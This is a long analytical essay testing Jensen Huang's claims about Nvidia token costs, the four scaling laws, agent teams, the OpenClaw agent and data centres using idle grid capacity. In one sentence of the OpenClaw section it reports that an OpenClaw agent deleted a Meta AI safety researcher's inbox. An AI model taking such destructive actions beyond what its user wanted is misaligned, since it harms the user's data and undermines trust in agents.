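In this more realistic test, the GB300's lead over the H200 depended heavily on the model. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, Nvidia reported up to 15 times more tokens per megawatt and up to 10 times lower cost, well below the earlier figures of 50 times and 35 times. For Kimi K3, the GB300 produced about 80 times more tokens per megawatt. This is likely because Kimi K3 needs about 1,490 gigabytes of memory and eight H200s have only about 1,130, so the model must be split across older machines connected by a much slower network.

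The extra links in the 72-GPU rack help most at moderate speeds. Patel and colleagues found that at 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in a GB200 rack, the first version of Grace Blackwell, made nearly three times as many tokens as the same type of GPU in an eight-GPU server. At 130 tokens per second the advantage had almost disappeared, because so few requests were running that they fitted in one small server. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* shows the GB300 rack costing $5.49 per million tokens at the fastest of three speeds, compared with $3.07 for the eight-GPU Blackwell server.

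Vera Rubin's improvement also depends on which GB200 results it is compared with. In July the cloud company CoreWeave tested a pre-production rack and reported ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200, the improvement Nvidia had promised. But Ibarra and colleagues noticed that the GB200 figures dated from 2025. Compared with a GB200 running current software, Rubin's tokens were only about 1.5 times cheaper at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and three times cheaper between 200 and 250.

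These tests do support what Huang said about expensive computers making cheap tokens. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning and running a GPU costs $1.84 an hour in a GB200 rack, $2.36 in a GB300 and $3.57 in a Vera Rubin. A Rubin GPU costs nearly twice as much as a GB200 GPU but makes 2.9 times as many tokens, so each token is 1.5 times cheaper.

In August Nvidia announced a much bigger lead for Rubin over the GB300, with up to 30 times more tokens per megawatt and, according to NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, 35 times lower token cost. Nvidia measured this itself with the AgentX sessions, at 160 tokens per second per user, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the results. In the July data, Rubin produced only about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 at speeds up to 100 tokens per second, and about four times as many at 200. Long agent sessions suit Rubin's larger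 and faster memory, but the GB300 may also have been close to its limit at the speed Nvidia chose.

Huang said in his keynote that Nvidia's token cost was "basically untouchable at the moment", but rivals have since beaten Nvidia in some tests. In September SemiAnalysis published the first outside tests of Google's Ironwood chip, which gave up to 50 percent better performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300, the Blackwell GPUs in eight-GPU servers. In SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX*, AMD's MI355X beat even the GB300 rack per dollar over part of the range. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, though, a million tokens cost about one cent on the GB300 and five on the MI355X at 55 tokens per second per user, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*. Nvidia is still ahead in many of these tests, but buyers now have to check the results for the model and speed they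 plan to use.

### Whether tokens get ten times cheaper every year

CoreWeave's outdated baseline is useful for judging Huang's yearly claim because it compares what a buyer could get in 2025 and in 2026, including a year of better software. By Ibarra and colleagues' figures, the cost of a token fell a little more than twofold at low speeds, about eightfold at 150 tokens per second per user and fivefold at 200. Huang's tenfold figure is slightly too high for the best case and far too high for slow, cheap service. Software alone seems to have cut the GB200's cost per token by a factor of three to five at 150 tokens per second.

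The step from Hopper to Blackwell gives a similar range. Spread over about two years, the 9.7-fold gain per dollar at 40 tokens per second is 3.1 times a year, and the 65-fold gain at 116 tokens per second is about 8 times a year.

Independent estimates of chip efficiency are much lower. The research group Epoch AI (2024) looked at calculations per watt across many chips in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. At that rate, efficiency grows 29-fold in a decade. Tokens per watt can rise faster because lower-precision numbers, faster links and better software also help. But "orders of magnitude every single year" doesn't fit any of the evidence at ordinary speeds.

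Huang's tenfold yearly drop looks much more accurate as a description of what users pay for a given level of ability. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and colleagues (2025) compared the prices of running many models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, Cottier, Snodin, Owen and colleagues (2025) at Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, depending on the test and the score.

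Most of that decline doesn't come from Nvidia's machines. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold improvement a year to better algorithms. A small new model may be as useful as a large old one, and its tokens far cheaper to make on the same GPU. If the total decline is 5- to 10-fold a year, that leaves a factor of roughly 1.7 to 3.3 for hardware and competition between sellers. Huang was talking about the cost of tokens from his computers, so he can't claim all of this improvement for co-design.

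### Why bills rise while tokens get cheaper

The cost of a token is what its maker spends to produce it, and the price is what the customer pays for it. The customer's bill is the price times the number of tokens. All three can move in different directions, and Huang often switches between them without saying so.

One company's price is the next company's cost. Patel and colleagues put Nvidia's gross margin at 75 percent, which means customers pay four times what the machines cost Nvidia to make. Crusoe, a cloud company, sold DeepSeek R1's output for $5.40 per million tokens. Patel and colleagues estimated that this output cost Crusoe at most $2.96, not counting idle time, for a gross margin of about 45 percent. If its competitors were short of capacity, Crusoe could buy better machines without lowering its price.

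GPUs were probably scarce in 2026. Huang said in his keynote that the price of renting an Ampere GPU, a type Nvidia had launched about six years earlier, was going up, and that prices for GPUs rented at short notice were "skyrocketing". If newer machines make tokens ten times cheaper every year, nobody would pay much for a six-year-old GPU when new ones were plentiful. Customers pay more for it because they can't get enough of the new ones, and while that continues, much of the saving goes to whoever owns the GPUs.

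Huang quoted a rent of $40–50 billion a year for a gigawatt of capacity. A gigawatt can power about 317,000 Vera Rubin GPUs if each rack draws 227 kilowatts, or about 460,000 at the 156 kilowatts per rack that Nvidia's example campus allows. The rent therefore comes to $10–18 per GPU per hour, roughly three to five times the $3.57 that Ibarra and colleagues estimate for owning one. If rents were close to the owner's cost one year and three times the owner's cost the next, a tenfold fall in the cost of making a token would lower the tenant's cost per token by little more than threefold.

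Even when token prices fall, total spending can rise because people use more tokens. Nvidia's August article cites a study of real usage by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The study found that an agent request uses 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat. Someone who used a million tokens a month at $10 per million would pay $10. If the price dropped to $1 per million and they switched every request to an agent, they would use 15 million tokens and pay $15.

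Customers also move to better or faster models instead of keeping the savings from cheaper tokens. Patel and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answers about 2.5 times as quickly for 6 to 12 times the price. Their own team used Claude heavily and was spending $6,000 a day on tokens by February 2026.

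## Four scaling laws and the demand for computing

If tokens keep getting cheaper to make, Nvidia can grow only if its customers want many more of them. Huang expects they will because of what he calls the four scaling laws. He says AI improves when developers put more computing into pre-training, when they put more into post-training, when a model spends longer on an answer, and when many agents work together. In its description of the pod, Nvidia advertises the Vera Rubin rack as a platform for all four.

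Researchers use "scaling law" more narrowly, to mean a formula fitted to many experiments that predicts how well a model will perform with more computing, data or parameters. Pre-training has a well-tested formula of this kind, but the evidence for the other three is newer and more mixed.

### Pre-training and the supply of text

During pre-training, researchers measure a model's errors in predicting the next token by its loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 10 percent chance would have a loss of 2.3. At 50 percent, the loss would be 0.69.

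In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as training uses more computing:

loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C is the amount of computing and C₀ is a constant. A formula like this, with a fixed exponent, is called a power law. Ten times more computing multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, regardless of how much computing the developer starts with. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times more computing, or about a million times more. The million-fold growth that Huang claims for the last decade would therefore halve the loss.

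A small drop in loss can still bring a large gain in ability, because the hardest tokens to predict include things like the next step of a proof. Such a flat curve is good business for Nvidia as long as its customers think each improvement is worth the money.

Kaplan's team had advised putting most of any extra computing into a bigger model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind corrected this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that the model and its training text should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, beat Gopher, which used a similar amount of computing but had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens.

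By that rule, one of Huang's 10-trillion-parameter models would need 200 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that usable public text written by people comes to about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032. The rule doesn't apply exactly to mixture-of-experts models, and developers can train on the same text several times, but the supply is limited.

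Huang told Fridman that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had said something like "We're out of data", and that the industry panicked. In a December 2024 talk, Sutskever argued that pre-training in its existing form would end because computing keeps growing while there is only one internet. More pre-training still helped after that. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI presented in February 2025 as its largest model so far, solved 36.7 percent of the problems in the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 9.3 percent for the older GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a far cheaper OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, solved 87.3 percent.

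### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Huang's answer to the shortage of text is synthetic data, which AI models generate. According to the podcast transcript, he said that AI can now take "ground truth", enhance it and generate an enormous amount of new data, so that computing limits training rather than data. He discussed this under post-training, the further training that turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant, but developers also use synthetic data in pre-training.

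Huang is right that quantity is no longer a serious obstacle. At $3 per million tokens, the price of the cheapest paid tier in his keynote, 15 trillion tokens would cost $45 million, which a large AI company can easily afford. Quality is harder, because without new material or a check on its output, a model can only rearrange what it has already learned. Huang argued that most of what people teach one another is also synthetic, since somebody made it up and others modified it, but people also add things they have seen or tested.

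Without either, training on model output can degrade later models, as Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed in Nature. They trained each generation of a small model on the output of the one before, and the models first lost rare material and later produced nonsense. Keeping a tenth of the original human text in the mix greatly reduced the damage.

Mixing also worked best in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, for which Kang and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models. Web text rephrased by a model was no better than ordinary web text when used alone, and textbooks written entirely by a model were notably worse. When there was plenty of data, models trained on one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone.

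Synthetic data may work better for code. *Apple sues former partner OpenAI*, a news round-up, reports that a 3-billion-parameter model IBM trained on 100 billion tokens of synthetic code beat the same model trained on 600 billion tokens of real code. IBM made the synthetic code by rewriting, and smaller models did this better, probably because their output was less consistent and therefore more varied. Kang and colleagues likewise found that generators larger than about 8 billion parameters didn't necessarily produce better data. If that holds in general, making synthetic data will need less computing than Huang's argument suggests.

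The other main part of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model tries a problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of reasoning more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, mostly with mathematics problems, and found that an S-shaped curve fitted the results:

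score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

C is the computing used so far, M is the amount that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, using three times M achieves three quarters of the possible gain, and using nine times M achieves 90 percent. The formula worked well enough to predict the result of a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours from its earlier stages.

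Unlike the power law for pre-training, this curve has a ceiling that more computing can't raise. Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model approach it faster. A company whose model is near the ceiling should therefore look for a better method or start from a better model before renting more GPUs.

### Longer thinking

Huang recalled people telling him that inference would be easy and that small, cheap chips could handle it. He thought this illogical because "inference is thinking", and thinking is harder than reading. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each step uses tokens. He was right that inference would need a lot of computing, although specialised inference chips also turned out to be a good idea, and Nvidia licensed Groq's.

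OpenAI's results for o1, its first reasoning model, give an idea of how much extra computing improves answers. In September 2024 the company reported that o1 solved 74 percent of the AIME problems when it answered once. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83 percent, and using another model to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93 percent. The first step used 64 times as much computing to gain nine percentage points, which would be well worth it for finding a new proof but not for doing homework.

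Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) tested longer thinking more directly in *s1*. Whenever their model was about to stop reasoning, the software added the word "Wait", which often led the model to check its work. Its score on the AIME rose from 50 to 57 percent, a gain of only two problems out of 30.

Longer reasoning can also make models less accurate. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) describes tasks where this happened, such as simple counting questions padded with irrelevant numbers, which increasingly distracted some models as they reasoned longer. A well-designed system has to decide how long to spend on each question, and for many questions that will be a fraction of a second.

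### Teams of agents

Huang's fourth law concerns agents that start other agents. "It's kind of like multiplying AI," he told Fridman. He compared it to running Nvidia, which he can expand far more easily by hiring people than by improving himself.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful test of this idea. It compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and task. In the first kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the second, a coordinator assigned the work and checked it. In the third, all the agents discussed the problem with one another, and the fourth combined a coordinator with some discussion. The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over the models.

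| Type of task | One agent | Best team | Change | Kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | Coordinator |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% | Discussion |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% | Discussion |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% | Separate |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% | Combined |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% | Combined |

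These are the best teams. Agents that worked separately did 70 percent worse than a single agent at planning, and the average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3 percent.

In the financial tasks, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did anything useful.

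Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once that agent can solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks. This is only a tendency, as the result for office work shows, and their full statistical model accounts for less than half of the variation in performance. Still, the finding suggests that as models improve, teams will become less useful for today's tasks and most valuable on problems that are still too hard for one agent.

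The main limitation in applying these results to Huang's argument is that the teams got no extra computing. Each team shared the number of steps that a single agent had, so each member could do less. This is a fair test for a customer with a fixed budget, but Huang was talking about adding agents and the computing to run them. The teams also had at most four members, the models dated from 2025 or earlier, and the software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks each, so small differences on those two tests mean little.

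*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested larger teams of agents on software projects. Tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose after that, so in bigger teams total token use grew faster than the number of agents. The measure doesn't account for software quality, so eight isn't necessarily the best team size. The title refers to a 1975 book by Fred Brooks, who warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because they all have to talk to one another. Eight agents form 28 pairs and 10,000 form nearly 50 million, so a very large team can work only if most of its members never communicate directly.

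### Ten thousand agents on one theorem

OpenAI has shown that such a team can succeed. On 8 September 2026 it published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in a finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). OpenAI claims that 10,000 of its AI agents solved the problem, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). The agents needed about 88 hours, and the model GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to produce a version that the proof checker Lean could verify, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

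If all 10,000 agents ran for the whole 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about 100 years. No customer would wait that long, so running agents in parallel was valuable even if it used many more tokens.

The result is weak evidence of how much each extra agent contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would have to give the same problem to 100 agents and to 1,000, several times each. OpenAI had also just built a much better model and started the project because of that "step change in performance", so the model may have mattered more than the number of agents. The agents worked on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, so the work of any that failed on other problems also counts toward the total. Willison reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI began only after hearing about his unpublished work on related problems.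 If the agents had a hint about where to look, they needed less searching than readers would assume from the headline.

A simple model shows why returns would normally diminish. Suppose each agent works alone and has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a proof. The chance that at least one of n agents succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n

A thousand agents would succeed 10 percent of the time, 10,000 agents 63 percent, and 20,000 agents 86 percent. The second 10,000 agents add much less than the first. Real agents can share ideas, which may improve these odds.

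Mathematics is also unusually well suited to this approach. It doesn't matter if 9,999 out of 10,000 agents fail, because Lean can verify the one correct proof. If the agents each wrote a business plan instead, someone would have to work out which was best.

### Huang's loop

Huang described the four laws as a cycle. Agents gain experience as they work, and developers keep the best of it as data for the next round of pre-training. They refine the new model in post-training, let it think for longer, and deploy better agents, which produce more data. He concluded that "intelligence is gonna scale by one thing, and that's compute".

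This forecast goes well beyond the measurements. The power law for pre-training has held over a very wide range, but the curve for reinforcement learning levels off, and the results for longer thinking come from particular tests. There is no established formula for teams of agents. Nobody has measured the whole cycle over many rounds, and it could speed up or stall.

Factors other than computing also matter. Gundlach and colleagues found that better algorithms let developers do more with the same machines. Developers also need a way to tell which experience is worth keeping, and outside mathematics and programming this often takes human judgement. Some experience takes a long time to collect however many GPUs a company has, as when an agent designs a drug and has to wait for the trial.

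Huang's argument is stronger as a forecast of demand. An agent that thinks ten times as long and uses ten helpers needs about 100 times as many tokens, even if its work is only slightly better. With diminishing returns, a company must buy more computing for each further improvement. How much of this demand turns into revenue depends on whether the improvements are worth the price.

### How Huang says he predicted agents

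Nvidia takes about three years to design a machine, and about six generations of AI models can appear and be replaced in that time. Fridman guessed that Huang had learned about agents early from the AI companies he talks to. Huang said it was easier than that: "You just reason about it."

Huang imagined a language model as a digital worker and asked what it would need. He said it would have to read the company's files to get the facts, do research, because nobody wants to wait for a model that already knows everything, and use the tools people use now. A humanoid robot in a kitchen, he said, is more likely to use the microwave than to beam microwaves out of its fingers, and if it doesn't know how, it can read the manual online. The same reasoning led to the storage and CPU racks in the Vera Rubin pod.

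Huang said this describes almost everything OpenClaw does, and that he had shown a matching diagram at GTC two years earlier. The reasoning is sensible, but agents were not a new idea by then. O'Reilly notes that AutoGPT, an early agent program, had appeared in April 2023. The hard part was guessing when agents would work well enough to justify new hardware, which no one can work out from a thought experiment. Huang acknowledged that models such as Claude and GPT first had to become good enough.

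### OpenClaw, "the iPhone of tokens"

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger published OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project, then called Clawdbot. Users message it on WhatsApp or Telegram, and it manages their calendars, sorts their email, runs programs and browses the web. In late January 2026 it gained 25,000 stars in one day on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and star projects they like. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and the project moved to a foundation, according to O'Reilly.

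OpenClaw is a program that connects a model of the user's choice to chat apps, a browser and other services. *Agents Unleashed* explains that OpenClaw keeps its memory in ordinary text files, which both the user and the agent can edit. One file describes the user, another sets rules for the agent's behaviour, and a third, HEARTBEAT.md, sets when the agent checks its applications. In Nvidia's transcript of his keynote, Huang compares OpenClaw to an operating system because it manages files and tools, schedules jobs and starts other agents.

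The heartbeat helps explain why Huang, as a seller of computers, was so excited about it. A chatbot uses tokens only when someone asks it something, while an agent can use them all night. If an agent woke every half hour and read 10,000 tokens each time (both figures are illustrative), it would use 480,000 tokens a day before anyone gave it a task. Huang compared it to the iPhone while discussing how many token factories the world will need. He seems to have meant that it gave ordinary people a reason to use tokens constantly, as the iPhone did for mobile data.

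He also called it the fastest-growing application in history and said in the keynote that it had done more in weeks than Linux had in 30 years. He was presumably counting GitHub stars, which measure enthusiasm rather than use. Linux runs most of the world's servers and, through Android, most of its phones.

Huang thought OpenClaw became so popular "because consumers could reach it". But Meta wanted to build its own version because OpenClaw was "far too complicated for most non-technical users", according to a report described in Gizmodo's *Meta Reportedly Building OpenClaw-Like Agent Called 'Hatch'*. OpenClaw could also be dangerous. One of its agents deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Nvidia offers a security add-on that restricts what OpenClaw agents can access and do.

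By June 2026 the volunteers who ran the project were struggling to make it reliable enough for companies, according to The Information's *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*. Interest among programmers remained high. Steinberger said in a talk that more than 18,000 people had reported problems or proposed changes in eight months, and that almost 3,000 had contributed code, The AI Corner reported in August. Version 2.0 followed in September with a simpler installation and security changes, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) shows that the developers were still adding features in October.

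Steinberger became an extreme example of the demand Huang had predicted. He said in October that he had spent $10 million on tokens in a month, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw creator says he spent $10M in tokens last month* (2026). At $3 per million tokens, that would buy more than 3 trillion.

Meta's agent Muse, which came out in September, may be the closest thing so far to an iPhone. Huang's comparison with the iPhone would include Muse, because he widened it to "agents in general" when Fridman questioned it. ClawBeat's *Meta admits Muse's likeness to OpenClaw isn't a coincidence* (2026) reports that the Meta executive Nat Friedman said Muse's product design was "heavily inspired" by OpenClaw, and that Meta wanted to reproduce OpenClaw's user experience and bring it to billions of people. Muse also uses the same name as OpenClaw for the file that defines the agent's personality. A separate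 system decides whether to allow each action, block it or send it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

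## Using the electricity grid's idle capacity

Producing more tokens takes more electricity, and a new data centre may wait years for it. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, cites waits as long as seven to ten years at some American utilities. Huang told Fridman that much of the power already exists. He said utilities build their grids for a few extreme days in summer and winter, and demand is far below that level 99 percent of the time. He guessed that demand is usually about 60 percent of the peak.

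Huang wants data centres to use the grid's spare power and to take less when hospitals, airports and homes need it. "I just wanna use their excess," he said, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript. He brought the idea up himself and said he would love to "get the message out".

### How much capacity is idle

A grid's peak load is the highest demand it meets over a period. Its load factor shows how heavily customers use it on average:

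load factor = average demand / peak demand

A grid that averages 53 gigawatts and peaks at 100 has a load factor of 53 percent. A load-duration curve gives more detail by showing demand in all 8,760 hours of the year, ranked from highest to lowest. The curve usually drops steeply over the few extreme hours and then slopes gently. A data centre that always runs at full power adds to demand in every hour, including the extreme ones, so the utility may have to build more plants and lines for it.

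Norris and colleagues used official hourly figures from 2016 to 2024 for 22 American grid regions, which account for 95 percent of the country's peak demand. The load factors ranged from 43 to 61 percent and averaged 53 percent, so the grid is used somewhat less than Huang said.

They then added a hypothetical new load, the same in every hour, and counted the hours in which total demand would exceed the region's record for that season. In those hours, the new load would have to drop until total demand fell to the record. The table shows how much load the 22 regions could take in this way.

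| New load | Share of peak | Hours a year with cuts | Hours with cuts of more than a quarter | Energy the new load gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 GW | 10% | 85 | 35 | 0.25% |
| 98 GW | 13% | 177 | 71 | 0.5% |
| 126 GW | 17% | 366 | 142 | 1% |
| 215 GW | 29% | 1,848 | 721 | 5% |

The top row supports Huang's 99 percent. A new load equal to 10 percent of the record peak causes trouble only when demand is already above 90 percent of that peak, which happens for about 85 hours a year, or 1 percent of the time. But the bottom row shows that demand is above roughly 71 percent of the peak for a fifth of the year, so "nowhere near" the worst case somewhat overstates the gap on many summer afternoons.

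The spare capacity is also harder to use than Huang's phrase "sitting there" suggests. Operators take many power stations out of service for maintenance in spring and autumn, when demand is low. The plants that stand idle the rest of the time are often the most expensive to run, and most of them burn gas. Norris and colleagues left out the limits on how quickly plants can start and stop. They also left out the reserve plants that operators keep beyond the record peak, though that omission makes their estimate more cautious.

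### Three changes to contracts and computers

Huang blamed the waste partly on data centre customers, who he said expect "six nines", meaning that the service works 99.9999 percent of the time. That allows about 32 seconds of outage a year. The average American electricity customer loses power for about two hours a year even without major storms, so data centres rely on batteries and diesel generators to do better. Huang suspects that contract negotiators ask for six nines without their chief executives knowing, and he said he would talk to all the chief executives about it.

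Huang also wants data centres that "gracefully degrade". If the grid operator asked a site to drop to 80 percent of its power, the site would move urgent work elsewhere and run the remaining computers more slowly. It would lose no data, but some answers would take a little longer. He added that a backup generator could supply some of the missing power.

Finally, he wants utilities to sell power with different levels of guarantee. A utility that needs five years to provide a fully guaranteed supply might offer a less certain one "next month", at a different price.

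The cost to the data centre would be very small. Dropping to 80 percent for 1 percent of the year gives up:

0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002, or 0.2 percent of the year's energy

That equals 17.5 hours at full power. A site that opened one day earlier because it accepted these terms would make up for a year of cuts. Huang says a gigawatt rents for $45 billion a year. At that price, the cuts would cost about $90 million a year, and each year of waiting to open would cost the full $45 billion. The site may lose an even smaller share of its work than of its energy, because a chip that runs slightly slower can also run at a lower voltage, so its power falls faster than its speed.

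### Why 80 percent isn't low enough

The weak point in this example is that the data centres only drop to 80 percent of their full power. Suppose a grid can supply 100 gigawatts and demand reaches exactly that on its worst day. If the grid connects 10 gigawatts of data centres and they drop to 80 percent, demand on that day is 108 gigawatts, so it still needs another eight gigawatts of supply.

Huang's version therefore removes only a fifth of the new peak demand. To use all of the headroom in the table, the data centres would have to stop drawing from the grid in the worst hour. In 35 of the 85 hours in the top row, they would have to cut their draw by more than a quarter. Running slower wouldn't be enough, but they could make these cuts by using batteries or generators, or by moving nearly all their work. Norris and colleagues count all of these as flexibility.

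Utilities have to plan for the deepest cut, but supporters of the idea sometimes don't distinguish it from the average cut. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025) write in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* that cutting power by roughly 25 percent for up to 200 hours a year could make room for up to 100 gigawatts. This closely resembles the 98-gigawatt row, where 25 percent is the average cut over 177 hours.

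### The Phoenix test and later trials

Colangelo and colleagues showed that software alone can cut power use by 25 percent. They tested the software in May 2025 on 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. Most of them work for Emerald AI, a start-up that sells the software, and others came from Nvidia, a local utility and an electricity research institute.

They first sorted the jobs by how much delay each could tolerate. Some jobs, such as answering live requests, had to run at full speed. Others could lose up to 10, 25 or 50 percent of their average speed over several hours. The software then chose among three ways to save power: limiting the power of each GPU, pausing a job, or giving a job fewer GPUs. A simulator predicted the effect of each choice, using measurements taken in advance for every job.

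On two days when demand on the local grids peaked, the utilities asked for a 25 percent cut in power lasting three hours. The cluster had to reduce its power over 15 minutes and return just as smoothly, without a surge of delayed work. It met the target both times, and no job slowed by more than its limit. The researchers also re-enacted a Californian emergency from August 2020, with a 15 percent cut followed by another 10 percent. The software kept to its limits in all 33 experiments, which included 212 jobs.

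In one of the four mixes of work, 14 of the 32 servers ran jobs that the software could not slow down. If all the servers normally drew the same power, the other 18 had to cut theirs by 44 percent to bring the total down by 25 percent. A cut that large would be harder at a site that mostly serves live chatbots. Norris and colleagues cite an estimate that inference takes about 60 percent of the energy an AI model uses in a year. But much of what agents do can wait, since nobody is watching an agent that works overnight.

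The test was also small: its 256 A100s, at 400 watts each, draw about 102 kilowatts, less than half as much as one Vera Rubin rack. The researchers measured only the GPUs' power, so the cut at the building's electricity meter may have been smaller. A cloud company also can't measure every customer's job in advance. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a later trial on a 130-kilowatt cluster. The trial added very fast power cuts and shifted work to times of cleaner electricity, while priority jobs kept their normal service. Emerald AI, Nvidia, Oracle and the British-based grid company National Grid took part.

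Some evidence comes from full-size sites. Norris and colleagues note that Google has reduced non-urgent computing when grids were under stress in Oregon, Nebraska, the American Southeast, Europe and Taiwan. A Bitcoin-mining company in Texas sometimes cut its demand by 95 percent, and in one month it earned more from this than from mining. Bitcoin miners can cut demand more easily than data centers that have customers waiting for an answer.

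### What Nvidia's power tools do

Nvidia's own equipment mainly deals with much shorter changes in power. During training, thousands of GPUs stop at the same moment to exchange results. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a site's power use can fall from almost full to 20–25 percent within seconds and recover just as quickly. These swings can disturb the voltage for other customers.

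The Vera Rubin rack therefore has capacitors that store 400 joules per GPU, six times as much as in earlier racks. They charge when the GPUs pause and discharge when the GPUs start again, which evens out the rack's demand on the grid. NVIDIA says this reduces peak current by up to 25 percent. At a GPU's maximum of 2,300 watts, 400 joules last about a sixth of a second, which is long enough to smooth the swings in power during a training run but too short to help during a heat wave.

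The rack can also move power between its CPUs, GPUs and switches as needed. Nvidia's methods for running more GPUs on the same amount of power may make Huang's proposal a little harder to carry out, because GPUs that already run below their maximum power can't reduce their power use as much before performance suffers.

A badly controlled cut in demand can be worse than no cut. Mughees and colleagues report that in July 2026 a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia caused data centres' protection systems to switch them to backup power, which removed more than 3 gigawatts of demand from the grid. This raised the voltage across the region until operators restored normal conditions. A similar fault in 2024 removed about 1.5 gigawatts. Flexible data centres would need to stay connected through brief faults and reduce their power only at an agreed rate, as the cluster in Phoenix did.

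### Local lines, long storms and idle chips

The most serious objection to the Duke estimate is that it ignores transmission. A region may have plenty of spare generation while the one line or transformer that serves a particular site is full. Norris and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that their figures aren't an accurate estimate of how much load a grid can take. Flexibility can still help if the utility asks for cuts whenever that line is overloaded. But the line may be overloaded more often than the region reaches peak demand, and somebody has to study each site to find out.

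Long storms are another problem. In the Duke study's 76-gigawatt case, the average cut lasts only 1.7 hours, but that average is a poor guide to an event like the winter storm of February 2021, when Texas had to cut customers off for nearly three days. The hourly data also include only the electricity people received, not what Texans would have used if they had had power.

At an illustrative $250 per kilowatt-hour, enough batteries to run a one-gigawatt site for 1.7 hours would cost $425 million, under 1 percent of the $50 billion that Huang says such a site costs. Enough for three days would cost $18 billion. Moving the work elsewhere is cheaper but requires spare GPUs in a region that the same storm has not reached.

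Most large data centres already have diesel generators, which can run for days but emit nitrogen oxides and soot. If many sites started them on the same hot afternoon, they would add to smog when it is often at its worst. Regulators could require batteries for short power cuts and allow diesel only in rare, long emergencies.

Data-centre owners also object that idle chips are expensive. By SemiAnalysis' estimate of $3.57 per GPU per hour, a 227-kilowatt Vera Rubin rack costs its owner about $1,130 for every megawatt-hour it doesn't use, while wholesale electricity usually costs well under $100 per megawatt-hour. Ordinary payments for using less power are too small to offset this cost, which helps explain why few data centres have joined such schemes in the past.

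An earlier connection is a much better reward, but the owner receives it only once. After the site opens, the owner has a strong incentive to argue for fewer cuts. The utility therefore needs a binding contract and a switch it can use if the data centre doesn't respond.

A flexible data centre can lower everyone's bills by using existing lines and power plants for more hours and helping to cover their fixed costs. But if the utility has to build more to serve it, other customers may end up paying. The Illinois utility ComEd reported that large customers had paid only 8.2 percent of the cost of connecting them, according to Norris and colleagues.

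### New rules in the United States and Europe

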